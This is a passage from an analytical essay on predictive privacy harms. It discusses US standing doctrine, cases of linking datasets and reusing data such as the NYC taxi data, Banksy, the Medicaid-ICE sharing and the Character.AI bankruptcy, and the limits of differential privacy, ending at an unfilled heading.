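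The unread inference fits only under Citron and Solove's category of autonomy harms, which includes lack of control over one's data, failure to inform people, and thwarted expectations. These categories are so wide that almost any unwelcome use of data would qualify. Citron and Solove define harm broadly because many privacy injuries are small, such as an annoying advert, but hundreds of companies inflict them on millions of people. A judge who looks at one plaintiff at a time never sees the total.

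American judges have often been unpersuaded by such arguments. In 1995 an Illinois appeals court ruled against cardholders whom American Express had profiled by their spending habits to create marketing lists. The court found that the lists were valuable because the company had categorised and combined the names, and that the cardholders had lost nothing of value. On this reasoning, an inference drawn from many people belongs to whoever drew it.

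To sue in a federal court, a plaintiff must also have standing, which requires a concrete injury. The Supreme Court applied this to false personal information in Spokeo v. Robins (2016). A people-search website had falsely described Thomas Robins as wealthy, married, a father and a professional. He said this hurt his chances of a job by making him look overqualified or unwilling to move. The Court sent the case back for a closer look at the injury, remarking that an incorrect zip code, for instance, would hardly harm anyone. The lower court then let Robins proceed.

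TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021) concerned a very crude inference. The credit bureau TransUnion had compared people's first and last names with a US government list of terrorists and other sanctioned people, and had marked those who matched as potential terrorists. The US Supreme Court ruled that 1,853 class members could sue because TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses. Another 6,332 had the same alert in their files, but they had no standing because no business had received it. "No concrete harm, no standing," the majority wrote, and it compared the unsent alerts to an insulting letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer.

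Under TransUnion, people can still sue in federal court over a false inference that costs them a job, but generally not over one that only sits in a file. The ruling is also a problem for Crawford and Schultz's account of Target, where the disclosure that doesn't depend on the anecdote was internal. The TransUnion plaintiffs argued that the company had "published" the alerts to its own employees. The majority replied that they had raised the point too late, and that many courts had traditionally not treated disclosure inside a company as publication. The majority was drawing an analogy with defamation, which concerns false statements. A plaintiff whose true secret was disclosed could use a different analogy, such as the long-established claim for intrusion on someone's private affairs, and might do better.

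Standing is a test of who may sue in federal court, not a theory of what harms people. State courts generally don't apply the federal test. Justice Thomas, dissenting, pointed out that courts traditionally let people sue over a violation of their private rights without proof of damage. Citron and Solove add that the majority's test, which requires a "close relationship" to a traditionally recognised harm, gives judges little guidance because the common law keeps changing. The test is especially hard to meet for predictive harms, which victims often can't see and which resemble few harms in older cases.

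### Whether it is privacy at all

María Angel and Ryan Calo, in *Distinguishing Privacy Law* (2024), object to the broad approach itself. They argue that since Solove's taxonomy, scholars have largely stopped asking what makes a problem a privacy problem, and the field has grown to include problems as different as consumer manipulation and algorithmic bias. They grant that this has produced many insights, but they argue that without a boundary, scholars can't say what the idea of privacy explains, or what privacy experts know that experts on discrimination don't. The objection clearly applies to Citron and Solove's list, which has a heading for discrimination, and to predictive privacy harm.

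Solove replied in *Against Privacy Essentialism* that privacy has no single core that could set its boundary. It is a group of problems that resemble one another in various ways, and a strict definition would exclude some of them just for neatness. Crawford and Schultz's housing example offers a more practical reply. Discrimination law relied on published adverts that enforcers could read, but prediction lets landlords do without them. To catch a landlord who discriminates this way, enforcers have to ask what he inferred and from what data, the kinds of questions privacy lawyers ask.

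That reply shows that privacy lawyers have useful tools, but not that the injury is one of privacy. Angel and Calo have a point about some of the examples. If an employer rejects someone because of a false label, the complaint is about accuracy, and the US Fair Credit Reporting Act already requires the firms it covers to take reasonable steps to get people's information right. If a landlord hides adverts from one race, the complaint is about discrimination. The concept of privacy is needed only where a company correctly infers something that a person chose not to tell. She may reasonably mind even though the inference is true and even if nobody has treated her worse than anyone else. Target's pregnancy predictions are the best example of this distinct harm, but they are also the example with the weakest evidence that anybody got hurt.

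## Why the harm cannot be known when data is collected

Privacy rules usually apply at a particular moment, so it matters when a predictive privacy harm first becomes visible. Crawford and Schultz imagine a pregnant teenager shopping for vitamins, who could hardly guess which visit would lead a retailer's software to flag her as pregnant. They ask when the retailer should have notified her and requested her consent, and find no good answer. They argue that the privacy problems of predictive software are often unpredictable, and that people may notice them only in hindsight.

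### Rules that act too early

US privacy law has traditionally regulated the collection, processing and disclosure of information. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts collection by forbidding unauthorized capture of the content of communications. The Fair Credit Reporting Act restricts processing by barring some uses of financial records, and the Video Privacy Protection Act restricts the disclosure of video rental records. Crawford and Schultz argue that predictive privacy harms can fall outside all three kinds of rule.

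Crawford and Schultz argue that rules on collection fail because nobody can assess the risk from a single tweet, "like", search or afternoon drive. Rules on processing fail because nobody can necessarily tell when a given kind of analysis will produce a harm. Rules on disclosure fail because the sensitive information may not exist until all the data has been transferred. For example, the FBI might collect crime records from many local police forces and then predict that a certain street is likely to house sex offenders. The local forces, they write, had no way to know what harm would result when they sent their records.

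Lawmakers would then have to regulate all data ever collected, processed or disclosed, or else struggle to decide which data to cover. Notice and consent are also difficult, because a company can't describe queries that nobody has thought of yet.

When a shop collects a single receipt for vitamins, it can't know what harm might follow, but shops collect receipts in bulk. A manager who sets up a loyalty scheme knows that the shop will hold years of purchases by thousands of people, and she can ask what all of it together might reveal. Some single items are also plainly sensitive, such as a search for an abortion clinic. Because the harm from many other items can't be known in advance, officials can't reliably sort individual items into safe and dangerous ones. That is a serious problem for laws built on categories such as personally identifiable information (PII), but it doesn't make the risk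 of the whole collection unknowable.

Crawford and Schultz support the premise about processing with a theorem on differential privacy, but the theorem covers a narrower question than theirs. Their main example counts against the premise, because Target's marketers asked for a way to find pregnant customers and so knew which sensitive fact the analysis would produce before Andrew Pole had built anything. The premise is stronger when nobody chooses which fact to look for. Suppose a shop's software sorts customers into 50 groups by their purchases, and one group responds well to adverts for unscented lotion. The staff may send that group those adverts for months without realising that it consists largely of pregnant women.

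People can sometimes foresee a prediction before it exists, so the fact that it doesn't exist yet isn't enough to support the disclosure premise that nobody can foresee it. Insurers set prices every year for fires that haven't started. Police forces that send their records to an agency known for mapping crime can expect it to make predictions about streets, though they can't say which ones. The FBI example does show that a rule about a category of information can't take effect before any such information exists. A ban on disclosing predictions about sex offenders would not have covered the original crime records.

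Crawford and Schultz's wording also varies in strength. They write that "we cannot know in advance exactly when" an algorithm will predict something personal about an individual, but conclude only that drawing legal lines is "extremely difficult". Whether a harm is foreseeable depends on how much detail foreseeing it requires. An insurer can estimate how many houses in a city will burn next year, though nobody can say which ones or on what date. Similarly, it is sometimes possible to foresee the general kind of privacy harm and roughly how likely it is, without knowing whom it will affect or when. How often this is possible depends on where the uncertainty comes from.

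### Combining datasets

The harm is hard to foresee when data is collected partly because two datasets that look harmless separately can reveal a great deal together. *Big Data Privacy in Emerging Market Fintech and Financial Services* (Blumenstock and Kohli, 2023) gives the example of a woman who visits an obstetrician and, a week later, a shop that sells maternity clothes. Either visit alone has several likely explanations, but together they strongly suggest that she is pregnant.

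The example of the invented shop can be used to quantify this. The shop estimated a 29% chance of pregnancy for a customer who bought certain vitamins and plain soap. Suppose it now buys another company's location records and finds a second signal that is ten times as common among pregnant customers as among the rest. Suppose also that, within each of these two groups, showing one signal doesn't change a customer's chance of showing the other.

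Of the 414 customers the shop had flagged, 120 were pregnant and 294 were not, so the odds of pregnancy were about 0.41 to 1. The second signal multiplies those odds by ten, to about 4.1 to 1, which is a probability of 4.1 ÷ 5.1, or about 80%. For example, if 50% of the pregnant customers and 5% of the others show the second signal, then about 60 pregnant customers and 15 others show both signals, and 60 out of 75 is 80%.

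On its own, the second signal would have raised the estimated chance that a customer was pregnant from 2% to only about 17%. The company that sold the location records could honestly have told a regulator that they were weak evidence of pregnancy. The shop could have said much the same about its receipts. Neither could have calculated the 80% without the other's records, because the result depends on how far the signals overlap. If every customer who bought the vitamins also showed the location pattern, the second signal would add nothing and the estimate would stay at 29%.

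The number of possible dataset combinations grows quickly. Twenty datasets allow 190 pairs and 1,048,555 combinations of two or more (2²⁰, minus the 20 single datasets and the option of choosing none). A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each combination, working 2,000 hours a year, would need about 87 years, and adding one more dataset would roughly double that time.

All twenty datasets together reveal at least as much as any selection from them, so a reviewer who holds all twenty can examine the full set and ignore the other 1,048,554 combinations. But usually nobody holds all twenty, and somebody may publish a twenty-first next year. The reviewer can't know the auxiliary information, meaning whatever else an observer already has or will get.

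### Taxi rides and graffiti

New York City's Taxi and Limousine Commission released a dataset of 173 million cab rides from 2013, including the fare, the tip, and the time and place of each pickup and drop-off. The commission had replaced each taxi's medallion number with a scrambled code, called a hash. Because the real numbers follow a few short formats, anyone could hash every possible number and look for matches. *Where are human subjects in Big Data research?* (Metcalf and Crawford, 2016) describes how researchers soon did this and could then work out a driver's annual income and infer his home address.

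A data scientist at the company Neustar combined the rides with celebrity blogs to track well-known actors. He also predicted the home addresses of people who frequented strip clubs. Another researcher showed how to guess which drivers were devout Muslims by looking at who stopped at prayer times.

Metcalf and Crawford concede that the data might have been much harder to de-anonymise if the commission had hashed it properly. Better hashing would have helped protect drivers' names and earnings, but it would have done little for the strip clubs' customers, because the commission openly published the pickup and drop-off points that gave clues to their addresses. Latanya Sweeney had found Governor Weld's medical records in "anonymous" data years earlier, so the commission had reason to worry about re-identification. An official who asked what a precise record of late-night rides might show could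 also have thought of the strip clubs. But even a careful official could easily have missed the inference about prayer times, which takes more imagination.

The other case concerns Banksy, a British street artist who keeps his real name secret. In 2016 researchers tried to identify him by geographical profiling, a statistical technique that investigators have traditionally used on serial rapes and murders. They searched electoral rolls for the former addresses of a man whom the Daily Mail had already named as Banksy, and for those of his wife. They added places where he had probably gone to school and played football, then compared all these with the sites of Banksy's works in London and Bristol. They tested nobody else, so the match is weak evidence that the man is Banksy. In an ethical note, the researchers wrote that they respected his privacy and had therefore used only public data.

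This was a small study, as Metcalf and Crawford say, and it didn't depend on patterns in thousands of strangers' records. It is closer to what Daniel Solove calls aggregation. But it shows that a harm can become foreseeable only after the data has been collected. The clerks who compiled the electoral rolls had no reason to expect this use of them, while the researchers who combined the rolls with a map of graffiti knew what they might reveal, because their purpose was to expose Banksy.

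Metcalf and Crawford think big data has made research data, at least in theory, "infinitely connectable, indefinitely repurposable". Cost and technical limits used to keep data close to the time and place of collection, and they argue that familiar ethical safeguards depended on those limits without anyone noticing. They were criticising proposed changes to the Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with human subjects, which would have excused most research on public datasets from ethical review. They object that the drafters tied risk to the kind of data researchers obtain and how they obtain it, when it also depends on what researchers do with the data afterwards. The taxi and Banksy cases support this view. Still, "at least in theory" is an important qualification, and Metcalf and Crawford caution against presuming that the worst uses of new knowledge are inevitable.

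### Other people's data

A person's exposure also depends on what other people decide to share. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, call this the "tyranny of the minority". When a few people disclose something, a company can learn which ordinary behaviour goes with it and use that pattern to infer the same thing about everyone else. At Target, the minority was the customers on its baby-shower registry, and their data meant that staying silent about a pregnancy did little to keep it private for other customers.

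The minority can be very small. Suppose a national chain has a million customers, 20,000 of them pregnant, and 200 of the pregnant customers (1%) join a registry. If 120 of the 200 show the vitamin pattern, the chain can estimate that 60% of all its pregnant customers show it, give or take about seven points. If 3% of the other customers show it, as in the invented shop, a flagged customer has about a 27% to 31% chance of being pregnant. Getting consent from the other 19,800 pregnant customers would barely improve the estimate. This holds only if the women who join the registry have similar shopping habits to those who don't, which may be false.

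Social ties can also reveal things that people never disclosed. Blumenstock and Kohli cite research from 2009 that inferred the sexual orientation of Facebook users from their social networks. Metcalf and Crawford describe a Brazilian study that linked a financial institution's records to Twitter profiles and found that people with similar access to credit cluster together socially and geographically. The Brazilian researchers noted that lenders could use this to judge applicants by their relationships. A lender could therefore rate a man as a worse credit risk because of his friends, even if he had never discussed money on Twitter.

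Economists call an effect of one person's choice on somebody else an externality. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) analyses the externality that arises when one person's data reveals information about another, using a model of a platform that buys data from its users. In the simplest example, two users have correlated characteristics. The platform values complete information about either user at 1. The first user values her own privacy at ½, while the second may value hers much more. The paper measures "leaked information" as the reduction in the platform's average squared error when it guesses a user's characteristic. If that error starts at 1 and the correlation between the users' characteristics is ρ, data about one user leaks ρ² about the other.

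The remaining values are invented. The correlation is 0.9, and a second user values her privacy at 3. The sale then proceeds as follows.

1. The first user is willing to sell, because the platform values her data more than she values her privacy. Her data leaks 0.9² = 0.81 of what there is to know about the second user, who loses 3 × 0.81 = 2.43 without having done anything.
2. The second user has only the remaining 0.19 left to protect. That is worth 3 × 0.19 = 0.57 to her, so the platform can buy her data for 0.57.
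3. Her data in turn leaks 0.81 about the first user, who now has little left to protect either. The platform needs to pay the first user only ½ × 0.19, or about 0.1.

The platform pays less than 0.7 in total for information it values at 2. The users give up privacy they value at 3.5, so the platform and the two users are together 1.5 worse off than if nobody had sold anything. The second user would lose 2.43 whether or not she refused to sell. As the correlation approaches 1, both prices fall towards zero.

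Selling would be efficient if the second user valued her privacy at 1 or less, though the platform would still take most of the gain. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse. In the example, the second user cares a great deal about privacy but still sells her data for almost nothing. Contrary to a common argument, then, low prices for data don't show that people care little about privacy.

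The example also complicates Crawford and Schultz's argument, because the platform and both users know the correlation and can calculate the leak before it happens. The harm comes from the incentives, so better foresight would not prevent it.

People rarely know how their data relates to a stranger's, and they may not know whether sharing it will help or hurt the stranger. *The Economics of Social Data* (2020) models an intermediary that buys data from consumers and sells it to a producer who sets prices. A consumer can learn from other people's data what she really wants, which helps her, but the producer can also learn how much she would pay, which costs her money. Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan conclude that nobody can tell in general whether the effect is good or bad, because it depends on the structure of the data and how it is used. In their model, as the number of consumers grows, each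 one adds less to what the intermediary already knows, so it can pay each of them less.

### Later techniques

People can also analyze data with methods that did not exist when it was collected. A person who posted holiday photographs before face recognition worked well had no practical way to judge what others would later be able to learn from them by computer, and neither did the company running the website.

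### A change of law

Even without better methods, a record can become more dangerous because circumstances change. On June 24, 2022, the US Supreme Court ruled in Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization that the Constitution doesn't protect a right to abortion, overturning Roe v. Wade, which had protected that right since 1973. Several states began enforcing bans almost at once. A shop's records might suggest that a customer was pregnant in March and show that she never bought anything for a baby. Before the ruling, those records were merely private. Afterward, in some states, they could help start an investigation, even if she had had a miscarriage. Most of the bans punish doctors and others who help, so the records could also endanger people they don't mention.

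Companies and regulators reacted within weeks. Google announced in July 2022 that it would delete visits to abortion clinics from users' location histories. In August the FTC sued the data broker Kochava, alleging that its location data from hundreds of millions of phones could be used to trace people to reproductive health clinics.

The best-known prosecution from that summer is a weaker example than it seems because the change of law didn't cause it. Police in Nebraska obtained Facebook messages in which a mother and her teenage daughter discussed abortion pills, and a judge later sent the mother to prison for two years. But the abortion took place before Dobbs and after the 20-week limit that Nebraska already had. The police also didn't need to infer anything, because they could read the messages. The case does show how useful private records are to prosecutors.

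Dobbs was also less of a surprise than it may seem. Thirteen states had already passed "trigger laws", which would ban abortion if the Supreme Court overturned Roe. When a woman gave a weather app her phone's location in 2015, nobody could have known when the Court would do so, but the legislators who wrote those laws were openly planning for it.

### A change of use

Medicaid is the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The federal agency that runs it, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), long refused to share patients' data for immigration enforcement. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) also had a policy against this use from at least 2013, which the government publicised to patients, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction*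 (August 2025). CMS began sharing the data anyway in June 2025. In July the two agencies signed an agreement that gave ICE access to the personal records of more than 78 million people, according to the states' complaint as summarised in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*.

A group of states led by California sued and filed statements from health officials and providers that immigrants were leaving Medicaid and avoiding emergency and preventive care out of fear. Some of the harm therefore occurred before anyone used the immigrants' records against them.

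On August 12, 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria blocked the use of the suing states' data for immigration enforcement. He objected that the agencies, without weighing the consequences, had dropped a policy that patients and states relied on, and he called the change a "bolt-from-the-blue reversal". He didn't find the sharing itself unlawful. In a footnote, he doubted that CMS could have kept its promise to patients if the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, had objected.

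The agencies then wrote the justification Judge Chhabria had asked for. On December 29 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed ICE to receive citizenship and immigration status, addresses, phone numbers, dates of birth and Medicaid numbers, but only for people living in the country unlawfully. Chhabria wrote that federal statutes clearly authorised this. He continued to block the sharing of medical records and of data about citizens and lawful permanent residents. The order protects only the 22 states that sued and does not limit what ICE can get about patients in the other 28 (Bangor Daily News, 2026).

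Those limits soon failed. In January 2026 CMS sent ICE data that went beyond the order, including a file on millions of people, some of them in the country legally. Chhabria temporarily halted the sharing in late May. According to Michigan Public's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026), court filings in July showed that ICE had passed the data on to Palantir, a data analytics firm whose app shows agents the addresses of people they may deport. CMS had also sent the January file to ICE a second time by mistake. ICE deleted that copy, then found that half a dozen users still had the original. An ICE official told the court it was technically difficult to promise that searchers had found every version.

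In the latest ruling, on September 3, 2026, Chhabria barred ICE from the Medicaid data of immigrants with valid visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. He told the two sides to work out the rest of the order's scope. Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* reports that he was unsure how the order should apply to people who came to the country as children and have temporary protection from deportation.

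Patients gave Medicaid most of this information directly, so this is mainly a case of reuse rather than prediction, but the uncertainty is the same. A patient who filled in a form in 2015 could read a public assurance that ICE would not use her address to find anyone. To foresee the harm, she would have had to read the immigration statutes, notice that they took precedence over the assurance, and guess that a later government would use them.

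### A change of owner

People who confide in a company usually have some idea who runs it, but its owner can also change. Character.AI let people hold long conversations with invented characters, and such chats can reveal a user's fears, health or sexuality without the user stating them. The company announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. TechSpot reported in November that 42 state attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The company says the service will keep running and users' data will move to the new owner, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

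Character.AI's users couldn't have known who would buy their messages when they typed them. But start-ups often fail, and their creditors want whatever has value. In 2000 the failed toy retailer Toysmart tried to sell customer records that it had promised never to share, and the FTC sued to stop it. Congress changed the bankruptcy code in 2005 to restrict such sales, so US law had addressed the general risk for more than twenty years before Character.AI's bankruptcy.

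### Harms that somebody foresaw

Some people foresaw many of these harms, which weakens the claim that nobody can know about them in advance. Barocas and Nissenbaum note that experts in the 1990s were warning that data mining posed insurmountable problems for privacy law. They cite three articles from 1995, one of them by Gregory Piatetsky-Shapiro, who much later published the sceptical article about Target and the pregnant teenager. ICE's 2013 policy is also evidence of foresight, since officials would have had little reason to reassure immigrant families unless they expected them to fear this use of the data. Target's marketers, who wanted a method that worked even on unwilling customers, had also anticipated that customers might object.

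These cases were chosen after the harm happened, when it is easy to find someone who predicted it and the warnings that did not come true have been forgotten. Measuring foresight fairly would require collecting warnings before the outcomes are known and counting how many were right. These cases can only show that "nobody could have known" is false for some well-known harms.

The people who foresaw a harm were seldom the people it hurt. Lawyers knew the immigration statutes, while patients read the reassuring web page. The teenager in Crawford and Schultz's example couldn't tell which purchase would expose her, even if the retailer could. Her ignorance is a good argument against relying on her consent, but it doesn't excuse the retailer.

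The law can act on a harm that is foreseeable in kind, even if its details become clear only afterward. In negligence cases, US courts generally ask whether a careful person would have expected that type of injury, and they don't require her to have predicted exactly how it would happen or to whom. A judge could apply the same test to a taxi commission that publishes the start and end of every ride. A careful commission might well not have expected the inference about prayer times, but it probably would have expected the one about strip clubs.

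Foresight wouldn't always be enough to prevent harm. Target wanted to find pregnant customers, and ICE wanted the addresses. In Acemoglu and colleagues' example, the platform profits from a harm that it can calculate to two decimal places. Such an organisation already knows what it is doing, so asking it to think about the consequences will change little unless somebody can make it stop.

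## What can be guaranteed in advance about later inferences

An organisation that can't list every harm its data might cause could still make a general promise, for example that nobody will learn anything about an individual from what it publishes. Statistical offices wanted such a promise long before big data. They publish tables about whole populations but must by law keep each person's answers confidential, so they need to know how much a table reveals about any one person.

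### Dalenius's goal

In 1977 the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a test for disclosure. Suppose an office releases statistics S, and D_k is a fact about one person, such as her income. A disclosure takes place if S lets someone determine D_k "more accurately than is possible without access to S", as quoted in *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022). Dalenius also allowed for external information, which computer scientists now call auxiliary information.

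His definition covers much more than re-identification. Any improvement in a guess about a person counts, even if nobody finds that person's record or becomes certain of anything.

Computer scientists later turned the definition into a goal: nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a statistical database that they couldn't learn without it. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) writes it like this:

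Pr[P(i) | M(D)] ≈ Pr[P(i)]

P(i) is any statement about person i, such as "she is pregnant", and M(D) is whatever the office releases from database D. The left side is how likely the statement seems to someone who has seen the release, and the right side is how likely it seems to someone who hasn't. To meet the goal, the office has to keep the two nearly equal for every person and every statement.

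Nearly thirty years after Dalenius's proposal, Dwork (2006), in *Differential Privacy*, proved that no useful database can meet his goal, however carefully its owners protect it. She developed the proof with Moni Naor.

### A height and a published average

Their example is about Terry Gross, an American radio presenter. Suppose her exact height is a secret, and somebody lets slip that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. This reveals little to a listener who doesn't know how tall Lithuanian women are. Then a survey of average heights by nationality gives 66 inches for Lithuanian women (an invented figure). Anyone who heard the remark and sees the survey can work out that Gross is 64 inches tall.

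Gross's secret would have come out even if she had refused to take part in the survey and the surveyors had deleted every name. The surveyors could have protected her secret only by withholding the average or by making it too inaccurate to use.

Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, show how to construct such a remark for practically any useful release. A simplified version of their method has five steps.

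1. The release is useful, so it answers questions whose answers readers couldn't have guessed. Write the answers as a string of binary digits, say 1011.
2. Someone who knows the whole database picks a secret from it and writes that in the same way, say 0110.
3. They compare the two strings digit by digit, writing 0 where the digits agree and 1 where they differ. The result, 1101, is the hint.
4. A person who has only the hint learns nothing. If the answers could equally well have been any of the sixteen possible strings, so could the secret.
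5. A person who has both the hint and the published answers compares them in the same way and gets 0110.

Cryptographers call this a one-time pad, and here the published answers serve as its key. Real answers are partly predictable, so Dwork and Naor use a randomness extractor to turn them into a shorter, nearly random key. If an office adds random noise to its answers, a "fuzzy" extractor can still recover the same key from any version close enough to the truth, so noise doesn't help as long as the answers remain useful.

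The advantage of having the release as well as the hint is at least

1 − (γ + μ + ε′ + 2^−ℓ)

Here ℓ is the length of the secret in bits, and γ is the chance that the database contains no secret of that length. The chance of working out a secret from the release without a hint is μ, and ε′ measures how far the key falls short of perfect randomness. If γ is 0.01, μ and ε′ are each 0.001, and the secret is 20 bits long, the advantage is about 0.988. Someone with both the release and the hint would almost always learn the secret, while someone with only the hint almost never would.

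Encryption does meet a similar standard, which Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined in 1982. An eavesdropper learns nothing from an encrypted message because only the recipient has the key. A statistical office can't separate intended readers from eavesdroppers in this way, since anyone who reads its tables may be a researcher, a snoop or both. Dwork and Naor describe the usefulness of the data as the obstacle to such a guarantee.

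They concede that their snoop is "arguably contrived". Whoever composes the hint has already seen the secret and could tell it to the snoop directly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *Inferential or Differential*, object that the proof treats the snoop as a computer program, while a human being may behave differently, so its practical meaning is unclear. This objection is weak, because a person needs only one subtraction to get Gross's height. How often such hints turn up in real life matters more, and the proof doesn't establish that. It rules out a blanket promise, but it doesn't show that any particular disclosure is likely or hard to foresee.

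### Differential privacy

Since the absolute promise was impossible, Dwork proposed a relative one, which she had defined with Frank McSherry. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a published result would be almost as likely without any one person's data. In symbols:

Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S]

D₁ and D₂ are two versions of a database that differ in one person's data. K is the deliberately randomized procedure that turns a database into a published result. S is now any set of possible results. The inequality has to hold for every S and every such pair of databases, in both directions.

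The organisation chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives a stricter guarantee. At zero, the data couldn't affect the result at all. At 0.1, one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.105. The factor is about 2.7 when ε is 1 and about 22,000 when ε is 10, which is a very weak guarantee. *Enforcing Demographic Coherence* (Bun, Carmosino and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found companies using values from 0.1 to more than 10, so someone who knows only that a company uses differential privacy knows very little about how strong its guarantee is.

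The usual way to provide the guarantee is to add random noise. Suppose a study publishes the exact number of participants who have fallen ill. If the count rises from 1,500 to 1,501 when one new person joins, anyone who knows that she joined also learns that she is ill. One person can change the count by at most 1, so noise with a typical size of 1 ÷ ε, or about 10 when ε is 0.1, is enough to hide her.

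This guarantee holds even for later uses that nobody has thought of. Suppose an employer who reads the study would have a 10% chance of turning a woman down if she did not take part. If she did, the chance would be between about 9% and 11%. The researchers don't need to know who will read the result, what else those readers know or what they will do with it. The guarantee covers only the effect of taking part.

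### A study of smokers

Mühlhoff's example of Alice, a smoker, shows how much the guarantee does not cover. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an insurer has 10,000 customers, 100 of whom will develop a certain lung disease. The insurer doesn't know how the disease relates to smoking, so it estimates everyone's risk at 1%. Researchers then follow about 10,000 smokers, 1,500 of whom develop the disease, and publish that count with differential privacy at ε = 0.1.

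| | Alice stays out | Alice takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer's estimate of her risk before the study | 1% | 1% |
| Smokers in the study who fell ill | 1,500 | 1,500 or 1,501 |
| Typical noise in the published count | 10 either way | 10 either way |
| Insurer's estimate of her risk afterwards | About 15% | About 15% |

On a policy that pays out $100,000, the expected cost of insuring Alice rises from $1,000 to $15,000. The insurer may raise her premium to match or refuse her, and she could not have prevented this by staying out of the study. (If 400 of its customers smoke, about 60 of the 100 expected cases are theirs. That lowers the risk for everyone else to about 0.4%, so most customers gain.)

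Under the guarantee, an insurer who put the chance that Alice had taken part at 50% could raise that estimate to at most 52.5%, and it couldn't use the published count to work out her diagnosis. The study still disclosed something about her in Dalenius's sense, because the insurer's guess about her health is now far better. Dwork acknowledges that "a bad disclosure can still occur", though the presence of the person's data will not be the cause.

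Dwork also designed the guarantee to weaken as groups grow. For a group of c people, the factor is e^(εc). With ε at 0.1, the factor is about 1.5 for a family of four and about 22,000 for a group of 100. She expects the protection to "disintegrate with increasing group size" because researchers use these methods to publish facts about large groups. Alice's higher premium results from what the combined data of thousands of other smokers reveal.

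### Is it a privacy violation?

The US Census Bureau's choice of differential privacy for the 2020 census led to a dispute in 2021. In a working paper, Kenny and colleagues had tested what people could infer from the Bureau's trial data. They used a standard method to predict the race or ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their surnames and addresses. The predictions seemed as accurate with the noisy trial data as with data from the 2010 census, and Kenny and colleagues concluded that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy.

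Ten researchers, including Dwork and Naor, replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*. Their example is Mr. S, a 40-year-old smoker. Before he was born, scientists already knew that smoking causes cancer, so their discovery didn't violate his privacy. "To conclude otherwise is to define science to be a privacy attack," they write. In their view, Kenny and colleagues had shown that the Bureau's system worked, because it hid what individual respondents had written and preserved the patterns in the population.

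Published census statistics inevitably reveal patterns. *Toward a Principled Framework for Disclosure Avoidance* (2025) gives the example of a single statistic that lets anyone infer with 90% certainty that a randomly chosen Maine resident is non-Hispanic White. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* considers guessing that each resident of a city block belongs to the block's majority race. It calls this a "simple inference non-attack" because the Bureau intends readers to see which race is in the majority. If every accurate guess counted as a privacy violation, the Bureau would have to stop publishing useful figures about race.

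The ten researchers were right about the census. Guessing someone's ethnicity from a surname and address works equally well if that person never returned the form, so it is no evidence that the Bureau exposed anybody's answers. But they also say of such a prediction, "It is not a privacy compromise, it is science." Finding out which surnames are common in which ethnic groups is science, but attaching a probable ethnicity to millions of named voters is an application of it, as when a shop uses a shopping pattern to flag a customer as pregnant. The researchers argue that the prediction isn't about the individual because it changes when she moves house. But a credit score can also change when a borrower moves, and a lender can still use it to refuse that borrower a loan.

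Both sides agree on the mathematics. Wang and colleagues had already pointed out in 2012 that differential privacy doesn't provide what they called inferential privacy, meaning protection against conclusions drawn from other people's records. *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?* examines this limit in machine learning models trained on public facts about people plus one private fact, the label, using a version of the guarantee that protects only the label. Anyone can run the finished model on the public facts and often guess the labels accurately. The guarantee limits only how much more accurate those guesses can be than the best possible prediction from patterns in the population. In the invented shop, it would keep the estimate for a flagged customer near 29% but wouldn't lower that figure.

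Mühlhoff objects to the 29% itself, since his definition counts a prediction from other people's data as a violation. In *How machine learning methods that claim to protect privacy fuel discrimination*, he calls predictive and differential privacy "antagonists". He argues that companies can train a model under a differential privacy guarantee and then apply it to anyone, and that the promise of anonymity makes people more willing to supply the training data. He also suspects that industry promotes differential privacy for this reason.

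He is right that the guarantee doesn't prevent such predictions, and Dwork agrees. He offers no evidence there for his suspicion about motives. "Antagonists" overstates the conflict, because the insurer would reach the same 15% if the researchers published exact counts, which might also reveal Alice's diagnosis. The guarantee adds to the harm from prediction only if it leads people to share data they would otherwise withhold. A chain of inferences that needs data from only 200 women on a baby registry hardly depends on such reassurance. The guarantee could matter more for something like a stigmatised illness, which few people would reveal without a promise of privacy.

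In *Protecting the ‘Privacy’ in Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2026), a report from Maynooth University in Ireland, Murphy and Shrishak make a broader complaint about privacy-enhancing technologies, which include differential privacy and ways of computing on encrypted data. They argue that designers of these tools reduce privacy to confidentiality, so a tool can work exactly as specified and still harm groups of people. Their most relevant example is Google's Topics, a now-retired system that let advertisers target people by subjects the Chrome browser derived from their browsing. Topics relied less on third-party tracking cookies, but Google and advertisers could still observe and predict what users would do.

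Their two case studies are Topics and an abandoned Apple system for detecting images of child abuse, so neither tests differential privacy directly. But their criticism of designers who treat powerful platforms as trusted parties does apply to Dwork's original set-up, in which a trusted organisation holds the raw data and protects only what it releases. A shop that publishes nothing can build its pregnancy model and score its own customers without needing the guarantee. Some companies add the noise on each user's phone, so they never receive exact answers, but they can still learn the pattern and apply it to whatever they already know about a customer.

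### Demographic coherence

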